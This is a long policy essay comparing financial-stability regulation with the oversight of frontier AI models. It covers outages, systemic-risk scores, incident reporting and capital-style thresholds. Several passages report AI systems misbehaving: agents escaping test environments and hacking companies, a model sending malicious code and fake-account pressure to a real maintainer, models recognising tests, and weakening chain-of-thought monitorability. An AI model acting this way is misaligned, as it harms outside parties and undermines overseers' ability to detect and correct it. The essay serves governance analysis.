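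The company then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests than before. The government let some American organisations have Mythos back on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. In *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Anthropic made three promises in exchange: to look for security problems itself, to help write standards for later models, and to tell the government about malicious use. Fable came back on 1 July, after 19 days.

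Two days after the shutdown, during a visit to Ireland, Carney said it was something that "can happen with over-reliance on certain models", The Next Web reported. He thought nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify". He also drew a comparison with the links between banks in 2008, saying that "we have similar things in terms of model risk". Bankers normally use "model risk" to mean the danger of trusting a faulty calculation, but Carney seems to have meant the danger of depending on too few AI models.

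A government order caused this outage, and because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, a ban on foreigners became a shutdown for everyone. Dependence did not cause the outage, but it determines how much any outage hurts. Financial regulators likewise distinguish a shock from a vulnerability, the weakness that makes the shock worse. Carney was talking about the vulnerability, so his point stands even though the shock was political.

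The case is still weaker evidence than his comparison suggests. The public had been able to use Fable for only three days, so a company that had adopted it could go back to whatever it had been using before. Users lost a service, but neither Anthropic nor The Next Web describes one customer's outage causing another's. A better test would be the sudden loss of a model that thousands of organisations had built into their daily work over several years.

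Diversifying would also require more than buying from two companies. A Canadian hospital using models from two American developers would be safe from a fault at one of them, but a single order from Washington could cut off access to both. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls, which may also make other countries less willing to cooperate with the United States.

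### One flaw in many websites

Frontier models can also help people find a weakness that many organisations already share. For example, researchers working with an AI model might discover a serious flaw in a programming language that most websites use, and the language's maintainers might then release a fix.

This would be common exposure on a very large scale. A bakery and a broadcaster may have no dealings, but if their websites run the same faulty code, an attacker can use the same method on both. Attackers can also learn from a fix where to look for the flaw. Each website must install the fix separately, so the slowest remain exposed after the method of attack has become public.

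Some owners might take their websites offline until they had installed the fix. The scare would then disrupt services even where no attacker got in, as fear can in a banking crisis. But a bank that hoards cash to protect itself weakens other banks, because it stops lending to them. Patching a website's software or closing the site for a day doesn't weaken other websites, and it leaves attackers with one less machine to use against them.

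### Bailey's warning to the G20

AI can also harm the financial system itself. Bailey (2026) warned about this at the end of August in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, and considered cyberattacks the most immediate concern. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes him as saying that frontier AI might change the "speed, scale and economics" of these attacks, and so damage confidence across the whole market. He thought this especially likely because banks depend on a small number of technology providers.

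This warning includes all four channels. Many banks share one provider and cannot quickly replace it, so a single attack could stop payments at all of them. Customers who cannot tell which banks the attackers reached may then withdraw money from sound ones. Investment creates direct exposure. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) notes that Bailey was also concerned about AI companies and large cloud providers investing in one another, because those links could spread losses from one market to the next.

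Defending against attacks has risks too. If AI helps people find more flaws, banks will have to patch their systems faster, and a hurried patch can bring a system down. Bailey wanted firms to be able to rebuild critical systems on empty machines, or "bare metal", after an attack.

He also wrote that many countries had no system for managing the deployment of advanced models, and he called for safe release "on a global basis", according to Seers of Reuters. The FSB (2026) promised only to look at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". Its members can tell a bank to keep backups, but most have no authority over a developer that is about to release a model. Another body would have to deal with model releases, and Carney's board is one candidate.

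Bailey was cautious about how likely such an attack is. In a July letter to a member of parliament, the Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, he wrote that frontier AI had planned and carried out cyber exploits by itself in test environments, so criminals could "in theory" use it to help them attack. His letter to the G20 explains well how an AI-assisted attack could become a financial crisis. But it doesn't show whether harm would spread as easily among hospitals or power stations, since they have no depositors who might panic.

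### Harm that does not need to spread

A person who uses a model to make a biological weapon, or a model that breaks into a computer system against its developer's wishes, can cause harm without a network of institutions to spread it.

*We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists several incidents of both types, misuse and loss of control, from the summer of 2026. Anthropic reported that people had repeatedly got past its safeguards to attempt cyberattacks, mass surveillance and weapons development, and had often succeeded. OpenAI admitted that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Google announced that its Gemini models had hacked three companies. In a test at the UK AI Security Institute, another model submitted malicious code to a real software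 project.

Hugging Face's connections to other companies had little to do with the harm it suffered. The three criteria from 2009 would be a poor guide to such cases because they measure the importance of the institution that fails. The model's abilities and the intentions of whoever or whatever directs it matter more here.

The separation is incomplete because developers run many copies of each model. If one copy tends to break out of its test environment, the others probably do too, so everyone who uses the model is exposed to the same risk. A way around the safeguards also works for anyone who learns it. But even without these shared weaknesses, a single copy in the wrong hands could do serious damage.

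The European Union's 2024 AI Act defines "systemic risk" broadly enough to include these harms. Under Article 3, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning the businesses and users from the developer downwards. Examples in the preamble include major accidents, help with chemical or biological weapons, and models that escape human control.

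The EU definition does mention propagation, then, but harm flows down the chain from one model to many users. In a banking crisis it also moves sideways between banks and back up to their lenders. The two definitions give different answers in several cases:

| Case | Financial definition of 2009 | EU definition |
|---|---|---|
| A bank fails on bad mortgages and its lenders fail too | Systemic | Outside the definition, because no AI model is involved |
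| Hackers use a frontier model to stop payments at many banks | Systemic | Systemic |
| A government order takes a popular model offline | Systemic only if financial services break down and hurt the wider economy | Doubtful, because the model's capabilities did not cause the outage |
| One person uses a model to make a biological weapon | Outside the definition, unless it goes on to disrupt finance | Systemic, going by the examples in the preamble |

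The third case is Carney's own. In June he was worried about dependence, which the financial definition covers well once "hospital care" or "electricity" replaces "financial services". The EU's lawmakers and the twenty governments whose statement Canada signed in September were worried about what models can do. A board with a mandate copied from the FSB would cover Carney's June concern but might leave out the one Canada endorsed in September.

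### Stopping a crisis once it has begun

Finance has three well-known tools for emergencies. As lender of last resort, a central bank lends to a sound bank that has run short of cash. Deposit insurance guarantees savers' money up to a limit, so they have no reason to join a run. In resolution, a public authority takes over a failing bank, often during a weekend, makes shareholders and some creditors bear the losses, and keeps essential services going, sometimes by moving them to another bank. The IMF, BIS and FSB noted that a firm's failure does less harm where authorities can resolve it quickly.

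AI has rough counterparts to these. Governments could keep spare computing power and an older model ready for hospitals that lose access to their usual one, much as a central bank stands ready to lend. A compensation fund would resemble deposit insurance. But the main benefit of deposit insurance is that it prevents bank runs by keeping savers calm, whereas a promise to compensate victims would not stop a hacker.

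The closest match to bank resolution would be for an authority to turn off a dangerous model and move its users to a safer one. Anthropic already does this on a small scale. When the new classifier blocks a request, the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Bailey came close to asking for such a power on 30 September, in an article on the Bank of England's website. He argued that the most advanced models were improving themselves, and that without a means of intervention the process resembled "a closed loop". He proposed starting with rigorous testing, before and after deployment, so that "intervention is both possible and effective" (Ingham, 2026, *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*). He thought formal regulation might come later but was not the right place to begin. The trade publication Central Banking headlined its report *Bailey calls for AI kill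 switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026), though Bailey's own word in the passages Ingham quotes is "intervention".

His colleagues have considered narrower versions. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reported that the Bank was exploring ways to halt trading if AI models went wrong. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank's staff blog, Bank Underground, suggested cutting AI agents off from payment networks, as banks already do with people under sanctions. This might stop an agent that has to pay for computing power, but not one that runs on hacked machines for free.

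A kill switch stops a service, whereas the three financial tools keep one running. If thousands of organisations depend on a model, turning it off would cause the kind of outage that Carney warned about. In 2008, governments rescued some banks because they feared the effects of closing them, and a model could likewise become too widely used to switch off. The threat to switch it off is credible only if its users have an alternative.

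Alternatives can also make a shutdown less effective. The Fable order showed that the US government could take an American company's model offline within hours. But if Anthropic's tests were right, anyone could still have found those particular vulnerabilities with a weaker model that remained available, so the order didn't remove the ability that had worried the government.

Acting late is also a bigger problem with AI than with banks, because some of the harm cannot be undone. A bank that runs short of cash on Friday can often borrow from the central bank before it opens on Monday, and a depositor who gets her money a week late has lost little. Google's models hacked the three companies in May, and by Millar's account Google announced it in September. Turning off a model at that point protects the next victim, but it cannot make stolen files secret again. It also would not reverse a death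 or stop the spread of an engineered virus that the model had helped design.

The contrast with finance is easy to exaggerate. Governments eventually repaired the banks after 2008, but many people who lost their homes or jobs never fully recovered. AI failures are often repairable. Anthropic blocked the bypass within three weeks, and its customers could use other models meanwhile. Banks that can rebuild their systems from bare metal can recover from an attack that wipes their machines. Software companies have decades of practice at rolling back bad updates, and most failures of AI products will probably require nothing more than that.

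In those cases somebody noticed the problem early and controlled the software. A developer can't control copies of a model that has leaked, as Llama-1 did. And if the first misuse is catastrophic, detecting it won't prevent the catastrophe. For such harm, nearly all the useful work has to happen before release. Bailey wrote in his July *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* that the Bank had called for stronger international coordination on testing frontier models before wider deployment.

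## How are weak points in finance monitored, and what could be measured for AI?

Financial authorities cannot predict what will set off the next crisis, so they look for weaknesses that would make it worse. Spotting a dangerous AI model before its release is a similar problem.

### How the FSB looks for vulnerabilities

The FSB's secretariat is too small to watch every financial market, so surveillance starts with the members. Central banks and regulators know their own countries, while the IMF, the BIS, the World Bank and the OECD contribute analysis covering many countries. A technical group discusses new risks, and the Standing Committee on Assessment of Vulnerabilities then debates how much each one matters, relying on members' judgement as much as their data. According to the FSB's *Vulnerabilities Assessment*, the committee concentrates on problems that could spread from one country's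 financial system to another's, which a national authority would find hard to see.

The committee reports to the Plenary. If a weakness seems to need new rules, it alerts other FSB committees or the standard-setting bodies.

In 2021 the Financial Stability Board gave its members a shared vocabulary for these debates that separates vulnerabilities, shocks and resilience. Suppose some investment funds have borrowed heavily to buy government bonds. The borrowing is a vulnerability. A sudden rise in interest rates would be a shock, because bond prices would fall and lenders would want their money back. The funds would have to sell bonds quickly, which would push prices down further. Their resilience is the cash they could use to repay lenders instead. Officials can find out how much the funds have borrowed and how much cash they hold, even though nobody knows when interest rates will jump.

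The FSB also sorts global vulnerabilities by whether they matter now, may matter in two to three years, or may matter only later. The two-to-three-year category would be hard to use for frontier AI, since developers may release several generations of models in that time.

The committee and the IMF assess unlikely but very damaging events separately, in the Early Warning Exercise. *Multilateral Surveillance*, by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, describes the exercise's audience as a restricted group of senior policymakers. Secrecy makes sense here because a public warning that a large bank might fail could start a run on it. An AI version would need secrecy because a detailed account of how a model could shut down a power grid would also help an attacker. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the warnings were any good or whether anyone listened.

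### The score for the largest banks

Authorities also assess the largest banks with a formula designed by the Basel Committee. Every November the FSB publishes the resulting list of global systemically important banks, those whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. Banks supply the figures, normally for the end of the year, and national authorities check them (Basel Committee, 2025).

The method has 13 indicators in five categories, and each category counts for 20% of the score:

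- Size has one indicator, the bank's total exposures, which is roughly everything it owns plus its commitments.
- Interconnectedness covers what the bank has lent to other financial firms, what it has borrowed from them, and the securities it has issued. Each counts for 6.67%.
- Substitutability covers services that others would have to take over. Payments and the safekeeping of clients' assets count for 6.67% each, and underwriting and trading volume for 3.33% each.
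- Complexity covers privately traded derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities held for trading or sale, at 6.67% each.
- Cross-border activity covers the bank's claims on foreigners and its debts to them, at 10% each.

For each indicator, the bank's score is its share of the total for all banks in the sample:

**indicator score = (bank's amount ÷ sample total) × 10,000**

The result is in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. If the sample's exposures total $100 trillion and one bank has $3 trillion of them, its size score is 300. A bank alone in the sample would score 10,000, as BIS's *Global systemically important banks* notes. The overall score is the average of the five category scores, rounded to a whole number.

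A bank that scores 130 or more goes on the list, in one of five buckets. Each bucket carries a surcharge, which is extra capital the bank must hold as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted so that risky loans count for more than safe ones). The thresholds and surcharges below come from the BIS, and the number of banks comes from *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a report on the list of 25 November by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经).

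| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |

A bank might score 250 for size, 300 for interconnectedness, 400 for substitutability, 200 for complexity and 350 for cross-border activity. Its average score of 300 would put it in bucket 2, with a surcharge of 1.5%. If it had $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, it would have to hold an extra $15 billion of capital.

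The Basel Committee caps the substitutability score at 500 because, according to the BIS, it found in 2013 that this category affected banks that dominate payments, underwriting or safekeeping more than intended. Suppose the bank in the example handled so many payments that its substitutability score was 900. The cap would lower its average from 400 to 320, keeping it in bucket 2 instead of bucket 3.

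### Judgement, window-dressing and delay

Supervisors can override the formula and move a bank to a different bucket from the one its score indicates, as the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* explains. Countries can also set stricter rules than the international method. Six American banks face higher surcharges at home than under Basel's rules, and the gap is the widest on record, as the journalist Joshua Walker (2026) reports in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, though reforms at the Federal Reserve could narrow it.

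Banks also know when they will be measured. A bank can shrink some of its business just before the end of the year and expand it again in January, which regulators call window-dressing. The Basel Committee (2026) finished changes to curb this practice in October, 13 years after it capped the substitutability score, and began consulting on a review of the whole method. Authorities that measured AI developers could expect similar behaviour. A company that knew the test questions could train its model to do well on them without making it safer.

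The process is also slow. The FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) used data mostly from the end of 2024, and a bank that moved up a bucket has until January 2027 to meet the higher surcharge. A two-year lag may be acceptable for a bank, whose business usually changes gradually, but an AI developer might replace the model that led to a requirement before it had to meet that requirement.

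### An illustrative score for developers

A similar score for AI developers could have five categories: number of users, critical services' dependence on the developer, lack of substitutes, cross-border use and dangerous capability. Nobody quoted here has proposed this version, and the numbers in this example are invented.

Shares would work reasonably well for the first four categories. A developer with 40% of all users would score 4,000, and an authority could measure dependence by counting the hospitals and power companies that cannot work without the developer's models. The bank thresholds would be useless, though, because the average score in a sample of only ten developers would be 1,000, and a cut-off of 130 would include almost all of them.

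Dangerous capability would have to be scored in absolute terms rather than as a share of the sample's total. If only one model can help design a dangerous virus and a competitor's model then gains the same ability, the first model's share falls by half, but it is no less dangerous. The score used here is the proportion of a set of dangerous test tasks that the model completes, multiplied by 10,000.

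| Category | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 4,000 | 100 |
| Dependence of critical services | 3,500 | 0 |
| Lack of substitutes | 3,000 | 200 |
| Cross-border use | 4,000 | 200 |
| Dangerous capability | 1,500 | 9,500 |
| **Average** | **3,200** | **2,000** |

Suppose Developer A has a popular model with modest dangerous abilities, and Developer B has a model that hardly anyone uses but that completes 95% of the dangerous tasks. The average ranks A well above B. That is sensible if the concern is an outage, but B should rank higher if the concern is a biological weapon, because one user would be enough.

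A simple remedy would be to give the strictest treatment to any developer with a capability score above, say, 5,000, regardless of its other scores or its average. This would do the opposite of the Basel Committee's cap, which keeps one extreme category from deciding a bank's bucket. Authorities could also replace the single score with two lists, one for dependence and one for capability. Two lists would be easier to explain and would reflect the difference between Carney's concern in June and that of the twenty governments in September.

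### What financial supervisors want to know about AI

Supervisors have begun to measure the financial sector's dependence on AI. South Africa, which held the G20 presidency in 2025, asked the FSB how authorities could monitor it. The FSB responded with *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), which draws on 28 survey responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation.

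The FSB distinguishes direct indicators from proxies, which stand in for things supervisors cannot measure. An inventory of what each bank uses AI for is a direct indicator. Patents, job advertisements and research spending are proxies, which supervisors can track without asking banks to fill in another form. But a bank with many AI patents may not use AI for anything important.

The part most useful to other industries covers banks' dependence on outside AI companies. The FSB deals only with finance, so the right-hand column of this table, which adapts the FSB's measures to hospitals, is an inference.

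| Question | Measures the FSB suggests | Possible measure for hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Would a failure stop essential work? | Registers of critical AI services; AI providers named in banks' recovery plans | Departments that could not treat patients safely without the model |
| Do many firms depend on the same provider? | Number of critical services each provider supports; market shares | Share of hospitals using each developer's models |
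| Could they switch? | Cost and time of switching; number of competitors | Days needed to install and check another model |
| How much of the sector would suffer? | Share of the sector's assets at firms that rely on outside AI for critical operations | Share of patients at dependent hospitals |

In a 2024 survey of financial firms in Britain by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the firms' conduct, outside companies had implemented 33% of the AI uses that firms reported, up from 17% in 2022. The three leading providers of models accounted for 44% of all the providers that firms named, up from 18%. But only about 16% of the uses implemented by outside companies were highly important to the business, according to the firms' own ratings. Firms' dependence on outside companies was growing quickly, but mostly in work they could do without for a while.

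Supervisors lack much of the other information. They do not share a definition of AI, and banks disagree about whether a model they bought and adapted is their own or a third party's. Fewer than half of the respondents collect data every year, and none collect it more often. Supervisors generally survey banks and not the AI companies, many of which are outside their authority. The FSB found little evidence that anyone was examining in depth whether banks could switch to another provider.

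Supervisors know even less about whether AI makes traders act alike. The FSB had no direct indicator for this, so it suggested counting how many firms use the same model. It also mentioned a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, which found that trading volumes and price swings were associated with ChatGPT outages. Outages could also serve as natural experiments in other industries. For example, a rise in hospital waiting times during a three-hour outage would be better evidence that hospitals depend on a model than a manager's answer to a questionnaire.

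The FSB devoted a box to misaligned AI systems, whose goals or behaviour differ from what their developers or users intended. It suggested looking at banks' lists of models and at how banks manage risk, but admitted that methods for finding misalignment were not well developed. The FSB therefore gave practical suggestions for measuring dependence on AI but almost no indicators of how the models themselves behave.

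### The evidence on frontier models

Governments rely mainly on AI safety institutes to look for weak points in AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in 2023, has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its tests cover hacking, chemistry and biology, among other subjects. AISI examines models before and after release and works with developers to fix weak safeguards, according to the report's factsheet.

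AISI's work is the nearest thing AI has to bank supervision, but the institute is in a weaker position than a bank supervisor, which can demand figures and punish a bank that refuses to supply them. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AISI is not seeking to "mandate requirements for frontier developers". The institute offers expertise and hopes that companies will cooperate.

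Developers know more about their models than anyone else, and some publish risk reports explaining what could go wrong and why they think the danger is acceptable. These reports can describe models, training and internal safeguards that outsiders never see. But the company is judging its own product, and it may leave out details for security or commercial reasons. Outside review helps. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's risk report in October 2026.

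Two international panels assess the science of AI. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and a large group of experts writes it, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, with 40 members who serve as individuals and publish a yearly report. Its broad membership gives a voice to countries that have neither a leading developer nor a safety institute. The two panels can compare findings, point out disagreements and tell governments where the evidence is weak. They do not supervise developers, so they mostly rely on what companies, institutes and researchers disclose.

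A technology stability board could bring this evidence together, as the FSB's committee does for finance. But FSB members bring data that banks had to give them, while much of the evidence on frontier models exists because a developer agreed to provide it or to let someone test its models.

Jake Taylor argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that AI systems' abilities are growing faster than the ability to check them. He wrote after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their systems hacked other organisations' computers during tests. Taylor, who runs an AI company and helped to set up the US government's AI testing centre, wants public, standardised tests, which would let a board compare developers. But companies could train their models on published questions, so a board would probably need some secret questions too, just as bank inspectors may arrive unannounced.

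### Models are becoming harder to monitor

Even a good test before release would not settle what a model does afterwards. Many models now work as agents for long periods, and developers often use a second model to monitor them. The second model reads the agent's actions and often its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. If the agent plans to steal a password, the second model may detect the plan and block it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

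In May 2026 the institute warned that this kind of oversight could become less reliable. The report behind AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 interviews with experts, so it was partly a forecast. The institute then examined the question in its own tests of frontier models. On 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In general terms, models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor can learn less from the text.

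These test results do not show that monitoring has failed in ordinary use, but they complicate any attempt to copy the FSB. An indicator of banks' borrowing still works when banks become larger or more skilful, whereas the progress that makes an AI model more dangerous may also make measurements of it less reliable. A board would therefore have to track the quality of its measurements as well as the results, and ask developers to report when a monitoring method stopped working.

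### Models that the public never uses

Some of the most capable models are not on sale. A developer may use a new model for months to write code and do research before releasing it, or may never release it. Before release, the model has no customers, so the first four categories of the illustrative score would be zero. A safety institute that tests models shortly before release might not see it either. The institute noted in October that risks were now emerging earlier, during development.

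An internal model can still do harm. Someone might steal it, or an agent might escape a test environment, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. The model may also have unusual access to the developer's computers, including those used to train the next model.

Banks have no comparable period of privacy. An American bank holding company above a certain size reports its exposures and other figures on Form FR Y-15, and it must calculate its score every year, according to a copy of the rules on CustomsMobile. This duty depends on the bank's size and activities rather than on the launch of a new product, and a risky position counts even if no customer knows about it.

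Reporting costs money, and regulators are trying to reduce the burden on smaller institutions. Joshua Walker (2026) calculates in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* that a proposed threshold of €350 billion would spare 24 banks from extra reporting, about 60% of those that now have to do it. For frontier AI, the burden would fall on only a few companies, most of them large.

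Developers could file a regular return listing every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, including models still in training. For each model, they could report the results of dangerous-capability tests, the number of employees and agents using it, the systems it can reach, and any incidents since the last return. National authorities could collect the details and pass a summary to the board, to limit who sees trade secrets and security weaknesses.

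California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) takes a step in this direction. It requires large developers to send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public cannot see them, and the office has no duty to inform the Canadian or British government. But Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that California's choices in applying the law will affect AI governance in other countries.

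### What an incident report would contain

Regular returns describe conditions on a certain date, while incident reports explain what went wrong and have to arrive quickly. Finance already has a common form for reporting operational failures and cyberattacks, the FSB's Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE). The FSB thinks authorities could also use it for incidents that involve AI.

The UK institute's test in July 2026, in which a model attacked a real software project, shows what such a report would need. The institute published its investigation in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Using the facts now public, the main entries in an international report might be:

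- **System and setting:** Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, in a government test of hacking ability, with internet access on and safeguards against hacking off.
- **Event:** malicious code sent to a project outside the test, and fake accounts used to put pressure on its maintainer, the person who decides which changes the project accepts.
- **Harm:** none, according to the institute.
- **Findings from replays:** telling the model that the target was real and had nothing to do with the test did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful.
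- **Other models:** newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

The setting belongs near the top because ordinary customers would not have had a version without those safeguards. In the last entry, newer models may have a lower attack rate because they really behave better, or only because they recognise a test. A reader who saw only the rate would miss the second possibility.

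The maintainer should hear first, within hours, because they can reject the code and warn the project's users. Anthropic would need to know just as soon, to check whether the model had done the same thing elsewhere. The national cybersecurity agency could look for other victims. Other safety institutes and developers would need a fuller account within days, since their models might behave the same way and their tests might have the same gap.

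The board could do little about a single piece of code, but it could compare reports and notice, for example, that models from three developers had all created fake accounts. Any single national authority could miss such a pattern because incidents can involve several countries. In this case, an American company's model acted during a British test, and a software project can have users anywhere.

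The case also shows how easily a reporting rule can miss an incident. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days, but here it was the tester who had the facts. A rule that applied only to developers would leave the first report to somebody with no duty to make it. Nobody suffered injury or damage, so a rule that required either would also miss the event. Carney's suggestion in Shenzhen included near misses, so it would cover this one.

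Developers and testers may still hesitate to report embarrassing mistakes. A board could make reporting easier by keeping early reports confidential and publishing the lessons once the victims were safe. The public explanation of the July incident took about three months. That is reasonable for a careful investigation, but another laboratory running a similar test in August would have needed the warning much sooner.

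## How are international financial standards made, and who would write them for AI?

A supervisor needs a rule before it can make a bank that is taking too much risk change. The Basel Committee drafts such rules for banks, the International Organization of Securities Commissions for stock and bond markets, and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors for insurers. The FSB coordinates their projects and takes the results to the G20. It occasionally drafts a standard itself. In 2015, when Carney was chair, it issued one on how much capital and long-term debt the largest banks must have available to absorb losses if they fail.

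### The capital ratio, from draft to law

The best-known rule in Basel III is a minimum ratio of capital to assets. At a summit in Pittsburgh in September 2009, G20 leaders asked for new international rules on bank capital by the end of 2010. The Basel Committee, whose members are officials from central banks and supervisory agencies, published a draft that December and took comments until April. It also collected figures from banks to see how the draft would affect them. Banks warned that holding more capital would force them to lend less, so the FSB and the Committee set up a group of economists, who estimated that the rules would slow growth only modestly.

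The draft left the most important number blank. The heads of the central banks and supervisory agencies agreed on it in September 2010, G20 leaders endorsed the package in Seoul in November, and the Committee published the full text in December.

At that point no bank had to comply. Canada's bank supervisor put the ratio into a guideline and expected its banks to meet the full requirement from early 2013. The Federal Reserve adopted an American version in July 2013. The European Union passed a regulation that became law in all its member states in January 2014. The international timetable let countries raise the requirement in steps until 2019.

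The formula is short:

**capital ratio = core capital ÷ risk-weighted assets**

Core capital is mostly money from shareholders and profits the bank has kept. To get the risk-weighted assets, the bank multiplies each asset by a percentage that reflects its risk. The amounts below are invented, but the weights come from the standard method in force when the Committee wrote Basel III.

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Weighted amount |
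|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of a highly rated government | $60 billion | 0% | $0 |
| Home mortgages | $100 billion | 35% | $35 billion |
| Loans to unrated companies | $65 billion | 100% | $65 billion |
| **Total** | **$225 billion** | | **$100 billion** |

The minimum ratio is 4.5%, so this bank needs $4.5 billion of core capital. A buffer of 2.5% adds $2.5 billion, for a total of $7 billion. The largest banks must also hold extra capital based on their place on the FSB's list.

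If the bank has $7 billion and loses $1 billion, its ratio falls to about 6%. It can stay open, but it must keep at least 60% of its earnings until it has rebuilt the buffer, which limits dividends and bonuses. The closer the ratio gets to 4.5%, the more the bank must keep. Below 4.5%, it breaches the minimum, and its supervisor can demand new capital or take stronger action.

### What could play the ratio's part for AI?

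The capital ratio divides a bank's protection against losses by a measure of its risk. Most proposed thresholds for AI measure only the risk. Two developers might train equally capable models, but one keeps its model behind strong safeguards while the other publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run and alter it. A threshold for computing power or dangerous abilities would apply equally to both. A counterpart to the capital ratio would divide safeguards by capability, but neither has an agreed unit.

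The simplest candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that bring extra duties if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 sets its line ten times higher, at 10²⁶. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

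Training a model with 300 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) would take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. The developer can calculate this compute figure before training starts, and an inspector could check it against records of chips and electricity, much as inspectors can check the figures in a bank's accounts.

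But training compute is a poor guide to danger. A developer can stay under the threshold by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers so that it gains some of that model's ability with little compute. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, many observers suspected it had distilled American models, though others thought it might have had access to banned chips (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). A developer can also get better answers by letting a finished model reason for longer, which adds nothing to its training compute.

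Compute thresholds also become outdated quickly. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every eight months, which is close to what the research group Epoch AI estimated for the decade to 2023. After two years, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using only 1.25 × 10²⁴, far below the European threshold. As training budgets grow, many unremarkable models would exceed it. The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but would have to do so repeatedly.

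Compute may therefore be more useful for deciding which models to examine than for deciding which are safe. Dario Amodei's June 2026 proposal uses it this way. Coin Insider reports that models above a compute threshold would need outside audits for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that did badly in these audits.

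Capability thresholds are closer to what governments fear. A rule might require extra safeguards for any model that can break into a well-defended network without human help. It is hard to prove that a model cannot do something, since a low score may only mean the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. A developer that wanted a low score would have a reason to test less thoroughly.

Tests also become outdated. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. Once leading models reach the top of a benchmark, it can't be used to distinguish between them, and a certificate is weak evidence about a system that changes after the test. The three writers would rather certify a developer's testing process and continuous monitoring than one model's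 score on one day.

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The developer of a frontier model might argue that it cannot help a novice make a virus, or that it can but the safeguards would stop the novice. The safety case is therefore the only one of the three that covers safeguards as well as dangers.

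It also gives the developer the most room to present itself well, because the developer chooses the evidence. A regulator needs experts who can find flaws in the argument, and a board could not easily compare a 200-page case from one country with a 300-page case from another. The format should last for decades, but a new model or a new way around the safeguards could suddenly make an individual case obsolete.

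### Bank risk weights are gamed as well

Financial regulators set standards before they had a perfect measure of risk. European rules gave eurozone government bonds, including Greece's, a risk weight of zero, and banks that held Greek bonds took heavy losses when Greece restructured its debt in 2012. Large banks can also use their own models to calculate many of their weights, which gives them an incentive to choose weights that make them look safer. In a 2013 study, the Basel Committee compared how 32 large banks assessed the same loans. The differences were big enough to move a bank's reported capital ratio from 10% to as low as 8% or as high as 12%, although most banks were within one point.

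The Committee kept the risk-weighted ratio and added cruder checks. Under the leverage ratio, a bank needs capital of at least 3% of its total exposures, however safe they look. The bank in the example, with $225 billion of assets, would need $6.75 billion, almost as much as under the risk-weighted rule. Under a later reform, a bank that uses its own models cannot count its risk-weighted assets as less than 72.5% of what the standard method would give.

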